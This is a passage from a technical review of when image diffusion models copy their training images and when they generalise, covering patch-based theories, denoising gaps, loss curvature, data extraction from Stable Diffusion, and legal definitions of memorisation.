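Gu and colleagues also reduced copying without changing the network or the data, by using weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. Raising it from zero to 0.05 reduced copying from 92% to 14% with 1,000 images, and from 61% to 0.03% with 2,000. The network was able to memorise sets of both sizes, so weight decay had moved the transition below 1,000 images.

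### When is copying worth the capacity?

A calculation for artificial data suggests how capacity and training-set size might combine. Suppose the images form clusters, with the images in each cluster scattered around its centre with variance s² per pixel value. A denoiser with room to store M points could store M of its n training images or learn the centres and the spread.

Learning the clusters leaves some training loss that the empirical denoiser avoids, because the denoiser does not identify the particular image behind the noise. At noise level σ, with d values per image, this extra loss is about

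d · s²σ² / (s² + σ²)

Storing M images leaves almost no extra loss on those images. On each of the others, it leaves about C · d · s², where C is between 1 and 2, because the denoiser returns the wrong image. Averaged over the training set, the extra loss is

(1 − M/n) · C · d · s²

Copying gives the lower loss when

M/n > 1 − σ² / (C · (s² + σ²))

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the crossover comes when the denoiser can store a fixed share of the training set. If σ = s and C = 2, that share is three quarters. Denoisers trained on such clusters copied in at least half of their outputs once they could store about four fifths of the set.

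This account differs from the one based on training time because it compares fully trained denoisers. A denoiser with too little capacity would have a higher training loss if it copied part of the set than if it learned the clusters, so longer training should not make it copy. Such a limit would produce the regime of architectural regularisation. The calculation cannot give a transition size for real networks, because photographs do not form neat Gaussian clusters and a UNet does not have a known number of storage places.

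### How labels bring copying back

Limited model size alone does not seem to explain why the UNet that Gu and colleagues trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produced no copies by the one-third rule, even after 12,000 passes. When they repeated the training with a unique label for each image as an additional input, more than 65% of the generated images were copies.

Random labels increased copying even though they carried no information about what the images showed. With 5,000 images and a single label for all of them, about 10% of the outputs were copies. With 1,000 random labels, each covering about five images, more than 90% were copies.

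The form of the empirical denoiser explains why labels matter. Without them, it must work out from the noisy picture which of the n training images is the most likely source, and its output changes abruptly where the answer changes. When an image has a unique label, there is only one possible source, so for label i the best output is

D(x, i) = xᵢ

This output does not depend on x. The network still has to store the image, but it no longer has to learn the boundaries between images. The experiment therefore suggests that the difficulty of learning those boundaries, and not only of storing the images, prevented copying at 50,000 images. However, the label input also adds trainable weights, so the comparison does not hold capacity exactly constant.

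Gu and colleagues saw the same influence in Stable Diffusion, which they trained further on small sets of photographs from ten classes. With 400 photographs, 22% of the outputs were copies when every picture had the caption "a picture", and 47% when the caption also named the class. Both figures fell below 1% with 2,000 photographs. Copying was much rarer or absent when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The transition for a model already trained on billions of images thus still depends on how many weights the new training can change and how specific the captions are.

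### Changing the training objective

In all the experiments so far, the network learned to recover clean images from noisy ones. Changing the training task can also move the transition. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a method based on ambient diffusion, which trains a model on noisy images.

Their method uses the observation that generation determines an image's overall structure at high noise and its fine detail at low noise. Copying the detail of a training image does little harm if the structure is new. They therefore choose a noise level σₙ and train normally below it. Above it, they train the network only on noisy images, using one version of each image that they make at level σₙ before training and keep fixed.

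Let y′ be this fixed noisy version, and add further noise to it to obtain x, whose total noise level is σ. A share σₙ²/σ² of the noise variance in x was already in y′. The best estimate of y′ therefore lies that fraction of the way from the estimated clean image D(x) back towards x, and training minimises the squared difference between

(1 − σₙ²/σ²) · D(x) + (σₙ²/σ²) · x

and y′. With σₙ = 1 and σ = 2, for example, the network's output has a weight of three quarters and the noisy image a weight of one quarter. With unlimited data, the best D(x) is the same conditional mean as in ordinary training. With a small training set, the exact minimiser reproduces the fixed noisy images instead of the clean ones. These are hard to memorise because their noise has no pattern to compress, and they do not contain enough information to recover the originals exactly.

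Shah and colleagues trained models on 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images, and tuned σₙ so that FID was about as good as with ordinary training, or better. They counted an output as a near-copy if its DINOv2 similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 for faces or 0.95 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Near-copies, ordinary | Near-copies, ambient | FID, ordinary | FID, ambient |
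|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 300 | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| FFHQ faces | 1,000 | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| FFHQ faces | 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 43.4% | 26.3% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 25.9% | 5.5% | 50.2 | 47.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3,000 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 40.7 | 39.9 |

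For faces, the ambient model trained on 300 images produced fewer near-copies than the ordinary model trained on 1,000. By this measure, the new objective moved the decline in copying to a training set less than a third as large. At 3,000 faces, where ordinary training produced almost no near-copies, the new objective made hardly any difference.

The size of the shift is uncertain. High DINOv2 similarity does not prove that an image is a pixel-level copy, and the researchers set the thresholds separately for each dataset without a control split. On CIFAR-10, the ambient model also produced more near-copies with 1,000 images than with 300, against the usual trend. This may be because the researchers tuned σₙ separately for each training-set size, since both very low and very high values bring back the copying seen in ordinary training.

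## Why can a modest number of images be enough?

In the experiments so far, networks stopped copying once the training set reached between a few hundred and tens of thousands of images. The empirical denoiser would need far more images to stop.

It copies because a noisy image usually identifies the training image behind it. Suppose the pixels of a greyscale image vary independently, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and the noise is as strong as the signal. Each noisy pixel then reduces the number of plausible sources by a factor of √2 on average. The 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image reduce it by a factor of 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, so only a training set larger than that would leave several plausible sources. For 64 × 64 images, the training set would have to exceed 10⁶¹⁶. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other and carry overlapping information, so a smaller training set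 of photographs would be enough to leave several plausible sources, but the number required still grows exponentially with the dimension.

The same calculation for a patch of 5 × 5 pixels gives 2¹²·⁵, or about 5,800. A denoiser that estimated each pixel from such a patch, rather than the whole image, could therefore learn from a training set of ordinary size.

### Pictures assembled from patches

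Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what such a denoiser would generate. They looked for the lowest training loss that a denoiser can reach if its output at each pixel q depends only on a patch around q. The solution resembles the empirical denoiser, but has separate weights for every pixel:

D(x) at pixel q = Σᵢ wᵢ(q) · (xᵢ at pixel q), with wᵢ(q) proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² over the patch / 2σ²)

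The empirical denoiser uses one set of weights over the training images for the whole image, so all pixels converge to the same training image. If the weights are computed separately for each patch, two distant pixels can converge to different training images, and the whole picture can be new.

The simplest case has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Let black be −1 and white +1, and let S be the sum of the nine noisy values in the patch around a pixel. As in the earlier example with two points on a line, most terms cancel, and the denoiser's output at that pixel is

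D = tanh(S/σ²)

The empirical denoiser uses the same formula, except that S is the sum over the whole image. Every pixel therefore receives the same value, and the picture ends up all black or all white. With patches, each pixel has its own S. As σ falls, a pixel turns white if its S is positive and black if its S is negative, so every pixel in the finished picture has the majority colour of its own patch.

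In a picture with a white top half and a black bottom half, a white pixel on the border has six white pixels in its patch, counting itself, and three black ones, so it stays white. A lone white pixel on a black background has eight black neighbours, so it turns black. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick always stay unchanged. The training set has only two images, but on a 32 × 32 grid whose opposite edges join, about 4.9 million striped pictures meet this condition, and many other shapes also stay unchanged.

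Convolutional networks have a second restriction. They apply the same filters everywhere, so they have little information about the position of a pixel far from the edges. Kamb and Ganguli therefore also derived a version that can use training patches from any position. Without patches, the second restriction would not prevent copying, because the model could generate only shifted versions of its training images.

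They then gave the theoretical model and trained networks the same noise seeds and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel, using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For UNets without attention layers, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.93 on four datasets. The theory also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the model forms each leg without information about how many others there are. For a CIFAR-10 UNet with attention layers, which link distant parts of the image, the theoretical model's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the empirical denoiser.

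Kamb and Ganguli had to set the patch size at each noise level by measuring the trained networks. Their theory therefore shows what a denoiser with small patches would generate, but not how small the patches must be.

### How much a patch can reveal

Hunt and colleagues answer this with mutual information, I, which measures how much a noisy patch reveals about the clean image behind it. The unit is the nat, and each nat reduces the number of plausible sources by a factor of e, or about 2.72. Identifying one image out of n takes ln n nats. For large training sets and patches with many values, they prove that the uncertainty about the source is

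ln n − I if I is less than ln n, and zero otherwise

The model generalises in the first case and memorises in the second. ln n is 6.9 nats for 1,000 images and 10.8 nats for 50,000.

If a patch carries 5 nats of information, about 7 of 1,000 training images remain plausible, or about 340 of 50,000. In both cases the denoiser averages over several images. If the patch carries 8 nats, only one image remains plausible in the smaller set, but about 17 do in the larger one. With the larger set, the denoiser can use patches with up to 57% more information before it memorises.

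This theory defines memorisation for single pixels and their patches. By this definition, the model trained on one black and one white image memorises once the noise is low, because telling two images apart takes only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, of information, and each patch soon contains enough to identify its source. Yet most of the pictures the model generates are new. A nearest-neighbour test would miss this kind of copying, as it would with the bedroom patchworks.

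Hunt and colleagues checked the formula by computing the remaining uncertainty for 5 × 5 patches and training sets of 256 to 16,384 images. The uncertainty matched the theory on two kinds of artificial data for which they could calculate I. For CIFAR-10 and faces they could calculate only an upper limit on I, and the results were consistent with it.

They also restored one training image and one test image from noise of level σ = 1. With 5 × 5 patches, both results were poor. Patches of 7 × 7 gave the best result on the test image. With 15 × 15 patches, the denoiser restored the training image perfectly but failed on the test image, as expected from memorisation.

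### Smaller patches as the noise falls

The largest patch that avoids memorisation depends on the noise level σ, because each pixel carries more information when there is less noise. If pixels vary independently with standard deviation s, each one carries ½ · ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats, so a square patch with sides of L pixels carries L² times as much. Setting this total equal to ln n and solving for L gives the size of the largest patch.

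| Noise relative to signal, σ/s | Nats per pixel | Largest L, 1,000 images | Largest L, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 15.1 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

Hunt and colleagues prove that real images allow patches at least this large, because correlated pixels together carry less information than independent ones. They also show that, for a broad class of images, the limit on patch size grows in proportion to σ · √(ln n). Because of the logarithm and the square root, fifty times as many images widen the patch by only 25%, so the denoiser loses little when the training set is modest.

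A patch also has to be large enough for good denoising. The denoiser removes noise partly by combining neighbouring pixels, and it needs more of them when the noise is stronger. The number also depends on the power spectrum of the images. In natural images, the power at spatial frequency k falls roughly as 1/k^α, with α slightly below 2. The noise has the same power at every frequency, so it hides details finer than a certain width. That width grows with the noise level σ as σ^(2/α), and Hunt and colleagues take it as the patch size that good denoising requires.

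If α were exactly 2, the required patch would grow in proportion to σ, just like the largest safe patch. A training set that was large enough at one noise level would then be large enough at all of them, whatever the size of the images. For α below 2, the required patch grows faster than the safe one, and larger images need more data:

ln n ∝ (image width)^(2 − α)

Suppose 1,000 images were enough at a width of 32 pixels. With α = 1.9, increasing the width to 1,024 pixels would raise ln n by 41%, to about 9.8, so roughly 17,500 images would be needed. With α = 1.7, also within the usual range for photographs, ln n would almost triple, and about 300 million images would be needed. The starting figure is an assumption, because the theory does not fix the constant of proportionality, but the example shows that whether a modest training set is enough depends heavily on α. On three datasets of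 small greyscale images, Hunt and colleagues found that the safe and the required patch sizes stayed close together, with little sign of the extra growth.

### Agreement early in training

The theory describes an ideal denoiser with a restricted view, so its relevance depends on whether real networks behave like one. Hunt and colleagues tested this on their UNets and DiTs trained on 10,000 images. Both types had attention layers, so neither was restricted to patches.

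Unlike Kamb and Ganguli, they did not fit the patch size to the networks. They set aside about 2,000 training images and enlarged the patches until the theoretical denoiser stopped improving on those images. The agreement between the theory and the networks is therefore a prediction. r² peaked at about 0.9 after the 10 to 30 passes already mentioned, then declined slowly.

| Dataset | DiT, 30 passes | DiT, 400 passes | UNet, 30 passes | UNet, 400 passes |
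|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

At the peak, networks trained on two disjoint subsets also generated nearly the same images from the same seed, and so did the theoretical models built from those subsets. But early networks tend to drift in overall colour, so Hunt and colleagues averaged the weights from five successive passes to get consistent results.

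The decline looks small in the table, but the researchers report that it is easier to see in the images. Early images looked like mosaics of patches. After 300 passes, a DiT's images showed coherent objects whose distant parts fitted together, and the images still changed little when the researchers used a different training subset.

So the networks departed from the theory because they had learned relations between distant parts of an image that held in both subsets, not because they had begun to copy. A patch model could capture such relations only with much larger patches, which would carry more than ln n nats and make it memorise. Small patches are one way to generalise from 10,000 images, but fully trained networks must also generalise in another way. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other biases that a network's design or training may create.

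### Does locality come from the network or from the images?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the small patches to convolution. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the patches come from the images. They measured sensitivity fields, each of which is the part of the Jacobian for a single output pixel. On CIFAR-10, a UNet and a DiT had similar fields, although only the UNet has locality built into its filters. Both resembled the field of the best linear denoiser, which depends only on the data's mean and covariance.

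At high noise, this linear denoiser keeps only broad patterns, so each output pixel depends on a wide area of the input. As the noise level σ approaches zero, its output approaches its input, so each output pixel comes to depend only on the same input pixel. The area shrinks as the noise falls, without convolution or any need to avoid memorisation.

If the training data determine a network's sensitivity fields, unusual data should produce unusual fields. In a network trained on centred faces, the fields changed with the pixel's position and followed correlations between facial features, such as the two eyes, rather than forming compact patches. Lukoianov and colleagues also trained a new UNet on CIFAR-10 after adding a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every image. Once the noise was weak compared with the added pattern, the W appeared in the network's sensitivity fields. A convolutional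 network can therefore learn to use distant pixels when the training images link them. The DiTs whose attention became more local as their training sets grew are also evidence that locality depends on the data, since their architecture stayed the same.

Lukoianov and colleagues also built a patch model that derives its patches from the data's covariance, and compared it with several alternatives, including the patch model from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* by Niedoba and colleagues. The table gives the average r² between each model's images and those of a trained UNet started from the same noise. A negative value means a flat image of the right average colour would have predicted the UNet's image better.

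| Model | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second UNet, trained separately | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Of the theories, the one using patches derived from the data matched best on all three datasets. On faces, however, the linear denoiser already reaches an r² of 0.82 without patches, so a high r² there is only weak evidence for a patch mechanism. On MNIST, the best theory's r² is about half that of a second network, which leaves much unexplained.

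Kamb and Ganguli's model scored 0.30 on CIFAR-10 here but 0.90 in their own tests. The two studies used different networks, and one reports an average while the other reports a median. Longer training could also have widened the gap, given the decline that Hunt and colleagues found.

Architecture still matters. In one of Kamb and Ganguli's networks, each output pixel could depend on at most a 17 × 17 area of a 32 × 32 image. The faces it generated were less structured than those from a UNet, which can use the whole image. The architecture can limit the area a denoiser uses for each pixel, but the training images influence how much of that area it uses. Lukoianov and colleagues similarly conclude that the architecture's main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

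The two accounts have also begun to merge. For three of their four datasets, Hunt and colleagues took the shapes of their patches from the linear denoiser, as Lukoianov and colleagues had done. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes the rival patch models in one mathematical framework, where they differ mainly in how they filter the noisy image before comparing it with the training images.

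However, data statistics alone do not explain generalisation. The covariance determines the best linear denoiser, but a network is not linear, and it would reach its lowest possible training loss by comparing its input with whole training images and copying them. Something else must therefore keep it near the simpler solution. One candidate is that the network learns training-set detail slowly, which fits the finding that agreement with the patch theory is best early in training.

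### What the training loss favours

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* that the true score, which would generate the source distribution exactly, does not minimise the denoising loss on a finite training set. A network with the true score could therefore lower its training loss by moving away from it.

The training points −1 and +1 show the size of this effect. Suppose they came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At σ = 0.5, the best denoiser for that distribution is D(x) = 0.8x, but the empirical denoiser is tanh(4x).

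| Denoiser | Loss on the two training points | Loss on new points |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true distribution, 0.8x | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Empirical, tanh(4x) | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Training would favour the second denoiser, although its error on new points is more than twice as large.

Ye and colleagues' second result is that a network must grow with the number of training images to implement the empirical score, whereas a more compact network can represent the true score. This is a reason to expect the regime of architectural regularisation. They also used the idea to prune DiTs, and report less memorisation with similar image quality.

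Neither result explains why training comes close to the true score. The loss result describes where the minimum lies, but not how training approaches it. The size result describes how the required network size grows, but doesn't establish whether a particular UNet is too small to copy 10,000 photographs. Favero and colleagues' network was large enough to copy its training images, yet it generated good new images before it began copying. Marion and Wu argue that explaining generalisation in diffusion models will require new theory, because neither classical learning theory nor the newer work on harmless overfitting in supervised learning covers this case.

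*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* offers a partial answer that does not depend on patches. It assumes that realistic images lie on a smooth surface of low dimension k. Learning exactly how images are distributed over that surface is slow. With n training images, the error shrinks as n^(−1/k), so for k = 20, halving it would take about a million times as many images. The paper proves that a coarse score, which captures the shape of the surface but not the fine detail of the distribution, can reach a rate close to 1/n, so halving the error takes about twice as many images. However, the faster rate applies to a different distribution from the true one. A model could therefore learn from a modest training set what a plausible image looks like, and still generate some kinds of image too often and others too rarely.

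## What can a model that passes the test still have memorised?

A model passes the two-set comparison if its outputs lie, on average, as far from its training images as from an equally large control split. This rules out widespread copying. The model may still copy a few unusual images, treat its training images differently from unseen images in ways its outputs don't show, or reproduce pictures that occur many times in its training set.

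### Copies of isolated images

Copying declines unevenly across a training set. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt studied which training images a model copies. They pooled the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, divided them at random into three equal parts for training, validation and testing, and trained UNets on subsets of the training part. Each model trained for a million steps and then generated 4,000 images. They kept the split fixed across evaluations, so the held-out images were the same for every model.

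They measured each training image's isolation as its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. They also calculated each image's copying rate from the ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images, using cut-offs from 1/6 to 2/3. At each cut-off, the copying rate rose with isolation. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first in crowded regions and lasted longest around isolated images, so a single model can copy in one region and generate new images in another.

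The ratio rule is more lenient around isolated images, which could produce the same pattern without any copying. To check this, Merger and Goldt replaced the generated images with held-out photographs. For these photographs, the average log-ratio of the two distances hardly changed with isolation, so the spacing of the training images alone does not explain the result.

Some kinds of picture are more likely to be copied than others. The models copied pictures of cars and trucks more often than pictures of aeroplanes and ships, which resemble one another because of their blue backgrounds. In a similar experiment on celebrity portraits, they copied portraits of people wearing hats more often than portraits of people without hats.

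A simple count shows why. Let p be the share of the source's images that lie within some fixed distance of a given point. A training set of n images has np of them there on average, and the chance that it has none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

With 10,000 training images and p = 1/1,000, about ten lie nearby, and the model can learn from what they have in common. With p = 1/1,000,000, there is a 99% chance that none do, and any training image that does fall there almost certainly has no neighbours. Even a million training images would put only one there on average. Merger and Goldt's theory predicts a sharp boundary between the two cases in very high dimensions, but the change was gradual in their experiments.

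A few copies of isolated images barely affect an average. Suppose a model generates 10,000 images, of which ten (0.1%) are copies. The copies lie 0.02 from the training set and 0.15 from the control split, while the other outputs average 0.15 from both. The average distance to the training set is then

0.999 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.14987

The average distance to the training split is less than 0.1% below the average distance to the control split. If the distances have a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error of their average is 0.0003, more than twice the difference between the two averages. The model therefore passes the test, but if a service used it to generate a million images a day, about 1,000 of them would be copies of training images.

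Counting close matches would reveal the ten copies if the researcher generated enough images. At a copying rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no copies, and a sample of 4,000 has about a 2% chance. The researcher could learn little about any particular training image from either sample, because even with 4,000 outputs, most of the 10,000 training images are not the nearest neighbour of any output.

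### Better denoising of the training images

A control-split test uses only finished images, but the denoiser itself can also carry traces of its training set. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, tested leading diffusion models for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added noise to training and validation images and measured how well each model restored them in one step. If E is the average squared error, the relative gap at noise level σ is

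G(σ) = (E on validation images − E on training images) / E on training images

A gap of 0.26, for example, corresponds to a PSNR gap of 1 dB.

All the models restored training images better than validation images. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, the gap was largest at noise levels of roughly 0.6 to 2.2, where the noise is about one to four times as strong as the signal. Late in training, the error on validation images rose at these noise levels while the error on training images kept falling. The gap grew with training time and model size, and shrank with more training data. Longer training and larger models usually also improve the generated images, so a model that produces better images can have a larger gap.

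To explain why the gap peaks in the middle, Kaiser and Kollmann start from the empirical denoiser D and give it an error of size δ, as if it knew the position of each training image only to within noise of that level. Its output becomes

D_δ(x; σ) = (δ² · x + σ² · D(x; σ̃)) / (σ² + δ²), where σ̃² = σ² + δ²

They study this formula for points on a circle, but the two training points at −1 and +1 also show how it works. The table gives the outputs with δ = 0.5 for the value 0.5, which is not in the training set.

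| Noise level σ | Weight on the unchanged input | Output with no error | Output with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.00 | 0.52 |

At high noise, both denoisers return something close to the average of the training set, whether the input came from a training image or a new one. At low noise, the denoiser with the error returns its input almost unchanged, which works equally well for training images and new ones. It pulls a new image noticeably towards a training image only at intermediate noise levels. Larger networks and longer training reduce δ, so the pull becomes stronger and the gap grows.

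This model explains the shape of the gap, but not how real networks generate clean new images. D_δ is the exact denoiser for a training set with noise of level δ added, so sampling with it would produce training images that still have that noise.

The networks seem to store, among other things, how distant parts of a picture fit together. When Kaiser and Kollmann made a model denoise small overlapping patches separately and then combined the results, the gap became much smaller. This fits the finding that local attention windows reduced the PSNR gap in DiTs.

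### Why sampling mostly avoids copies

Kaiser and Kollmann suggest that a denoiser can favour its training images without sampling returning them, because sampling rarely gives it the inputs where it favours them most. Training inputs are real photographs with equal noise added in every direction, while sampling inputs come from pure noise and the model's own earlier predictions. At intermediate noise levels, the two overlap little.

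Their evidence comes from the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, computed with DINOv2 features. The gap between training and validation images kept growing during training for one-step restorations of noised photographs, but levelled off or shrank for images generated from pure noise. It also stayed small when they stopped sampling at an intermediate noise level and took a single prediction from there.

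The two measurements are not equivalent, though. For the restorations, Kaiser and Kollmann compared restored training images with the training set and restored validation images with the validation set. For sampling, they compared the same outputs with both sets. Marion and Wu's triangle-inequality bound therefore applies to the sampling comparison and keeps the difference small however much the model copies.

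A revised version of the paper, *Beyond Sample Copying*, instead compares predictions made during sampling with their nearest training and validation images. With larger models and longer training, these predictions moved closer to the training images relative to the validation images, but did not become less similar to the validation images. The particular training set therefore still influences sampling, even though sampling may avoid most copying.

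The denoising gap matters for privacy even if no output is a copy. Someone with access to the denoiser can add noise to a photograph, measure how well the model restores it, and guess whether it was in the training set, which is called membership inference. Suppose the error averages 0.010 for training images and 0.012 for others, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each group. A guess based on one photograph is right only 58% of the time. A guess based on the average error of 100 photographs is right 98% of the time, if the photographs were either all in the training set or all outside it and their errors are independent.

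### Loss curvature

A researcher can also look for signs of copying during training without generating any images. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, propose measuring how sharply the denoising loss bends when the image changes slightly. If ℓ(x) is the loss for image x, averaged over noise levels and noise draws, the curvature is

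Curv(x) = Σᵢⱼ (∂²ℓ / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

The sum covers all pairs of pixel values. At low noise, a model that only copies its training images returns the nearest one, so its loss is the squared distance to that image and rises in every direction away from it. A denoiser that restores new images as well as training images has a nearly flat loss around each training image.

Sule and colleagues trained six models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures, and two on 128 and 10,240 greyscale celebrity faces. They compared the curvature with the share of copies among 10,000 generated images at different points in training. The average curvature on training images began to rise before copying did, then rose along with it. On the faces, the point at which curvature on validation and training images separated was a better sign of the onset of copying.

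On ImageNet, the validation loss alone could not reveal copying, because it kept falling in every model even though all but the one trained on 4,096 images eventually produced only copies. Sule and colleagues also considered stopping training when the relative difference between the two curvatures peaks. In their ImageNet runs, that peak came after about 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already copying. They acknowledge that a better statistic is needed to identify when copying begins, and that two datasets are limited evidence.

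Curvature also doesn't identify which images are at risk. In the face model that copied heavily, an image's curvature did not predict how often it appeared in the output. Sule and colleagues instead define memorisation of an image as how much its log-probability of being generated changes when it is removed from the training set. They prove a bound on this change that involves the curvature of the model trained without the image, but only under many assumptions. As a partial check, they removed the ten most-copied images from training sets of 128 and 1,024 images and retrained. The curvature roughly followed the difference in loss for most of training, but not once the models were heavily overfitted.

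### Repeated pictures in very large training sets

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) found that Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, copied some of its training images even though it was trained on more than 2 billion. They searched for matches among only 12 million of these, about 0.6%, so they probably missed many copies. Across the models they tested, copying did not consistently fall as training sets grew. The models they trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces produced full copies, whereas an existing model trained on the whole face dataset produced only similar faces. They also detected no copying in a model trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than Stable Diffusion's training set.

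Some of these outputs combined a copied object with a background from elsewhere. A distance between whole images can miss this copying. If an output takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, it cannot be very close to both photographs unless they are also close to each other. So Somepalli and colleagues also split each image's features into parts and recorded the best match between corresponding parts.

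*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* describes a search for near-identical copies. The researchers used the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set as prompts and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in total. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so they flagged a prompt if at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical to one another. They compared the outputs by patch distance to avoid false matches between plain backgrounds.

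This search, together with tests on Google's Imagen, found more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including company logos and photographs of individual people. One was a portrait of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz, at a pixel distance of 0.031 from the original. Because the search targeted the most-duplicated pictures, it does not give a copying rate for ordinary prompts. It could also miss images that the model copies only rarely. If a prompt returned its training image 1% of the time, 500 attempts would produce about five copies, and the chance of reaching ten would be about 3%.

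Isolated and repeated images are both at risk. A repeated image has many close neighbours, but they are copies of the same picture, so averaging them gives that picture again. In the empirical denoiser, k copies of an image multiply its weight by k. They also multiply its share of the training gradient by k, so the network should learn its details sooner. If the memorisation time is proportional to n/k, a picture repeated 1,000 times among 160 million would behave like a single picture in a set of 160,000. That is a large extrapolation from experiments on small sets of faces, but it shows how a model trained on a huge set can memorise repeated pictures as if the set were much smaller.

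The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that extraction from Stable Diffusion succeeds more often for images with more duplicates, and that removing duplicates reduces it. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), later work by Somepalli's group found that text prompts matter about as much as duplicates, and that copying is much rarer in models without prompts. This agrees with the earlier finding that giving each image a unique label brought copying back in a model trained on all of CIFAR-10.

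The evidence on newer models is harder to compare. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers trained it on a deduplicated collection. Many examples that earlier studies had listed as memorised had low SSCD similarity to their training images. *Broken Memories* (2026) still uses 219 memorised prompts for version 2.1 and 500 for versions 1.4 and 1.5, but these are test set sizes, not copying rates.

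*Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that there are few verified pairs of prompts and copied images for SDXL, a larger successor. The researchers therefore induced copying by training the model further on 51 known pairs. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) also induces copying, in SDXL and version 1.5, by repeating chosen images during additional training. Such experiments can test whether a remedy works, but they don't measure how often the original model copies.

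### What a passed test supports

The table sets out which claims a passed control-split test can support, assuming random splits of equal size without shared duplicates.

| Claim | Does a pass support it? |
|---|---|
| The model does not copy widely | Yes, for the prompts tested and the kinds of copy that the distance measure detects |
| The model never produces a copy | No. Even zero copies in 10,000 outputs is compatible with a rate of up to 0.03% at 95% confidence |
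| The model will not reproduce a particular photograph | No. This needs many attempts with prompts aimed at that photograph |
| Nobody can tell whether a photograph was in the training set | No. This needs a membership-inference test on the denoiser |
| The outputs contain no copied objects or backgrounds | No. This needs a search for matching parts |
| The outputs do not infringe copyright | No. This is a legal question about particular works |

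The choice of prompts matters especially for text-to-image models. Suppose one caption returns a training photograph in 90% of attempts, but only one request in a million uses it. The average copying rate over all requests is below one in a million, so a control-split test would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who types that caption will still probably get the photograph. Attribution decay does not remove this risk either, because it describes typical outputs.

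The legal meaning of memorisation can be broader than what a control-split test measures. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, propose that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model by any means, not only ordinary prompts. A model that rarely outputs copies could therefore still meet the definition. They argue that a model that meets it is itself a "copy" under US copyright law, though not necessarily an infringing one. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object that a successful reconstruction often depends on the user's prior knowledge of the work and does not prove that the model contains a legal copy. They consider memorisation neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. For example, a near-exact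 copy of a public-domain picture does not infringe copyright, but a new picture of a protected fictional character might, even if it differs greatly from every training image.
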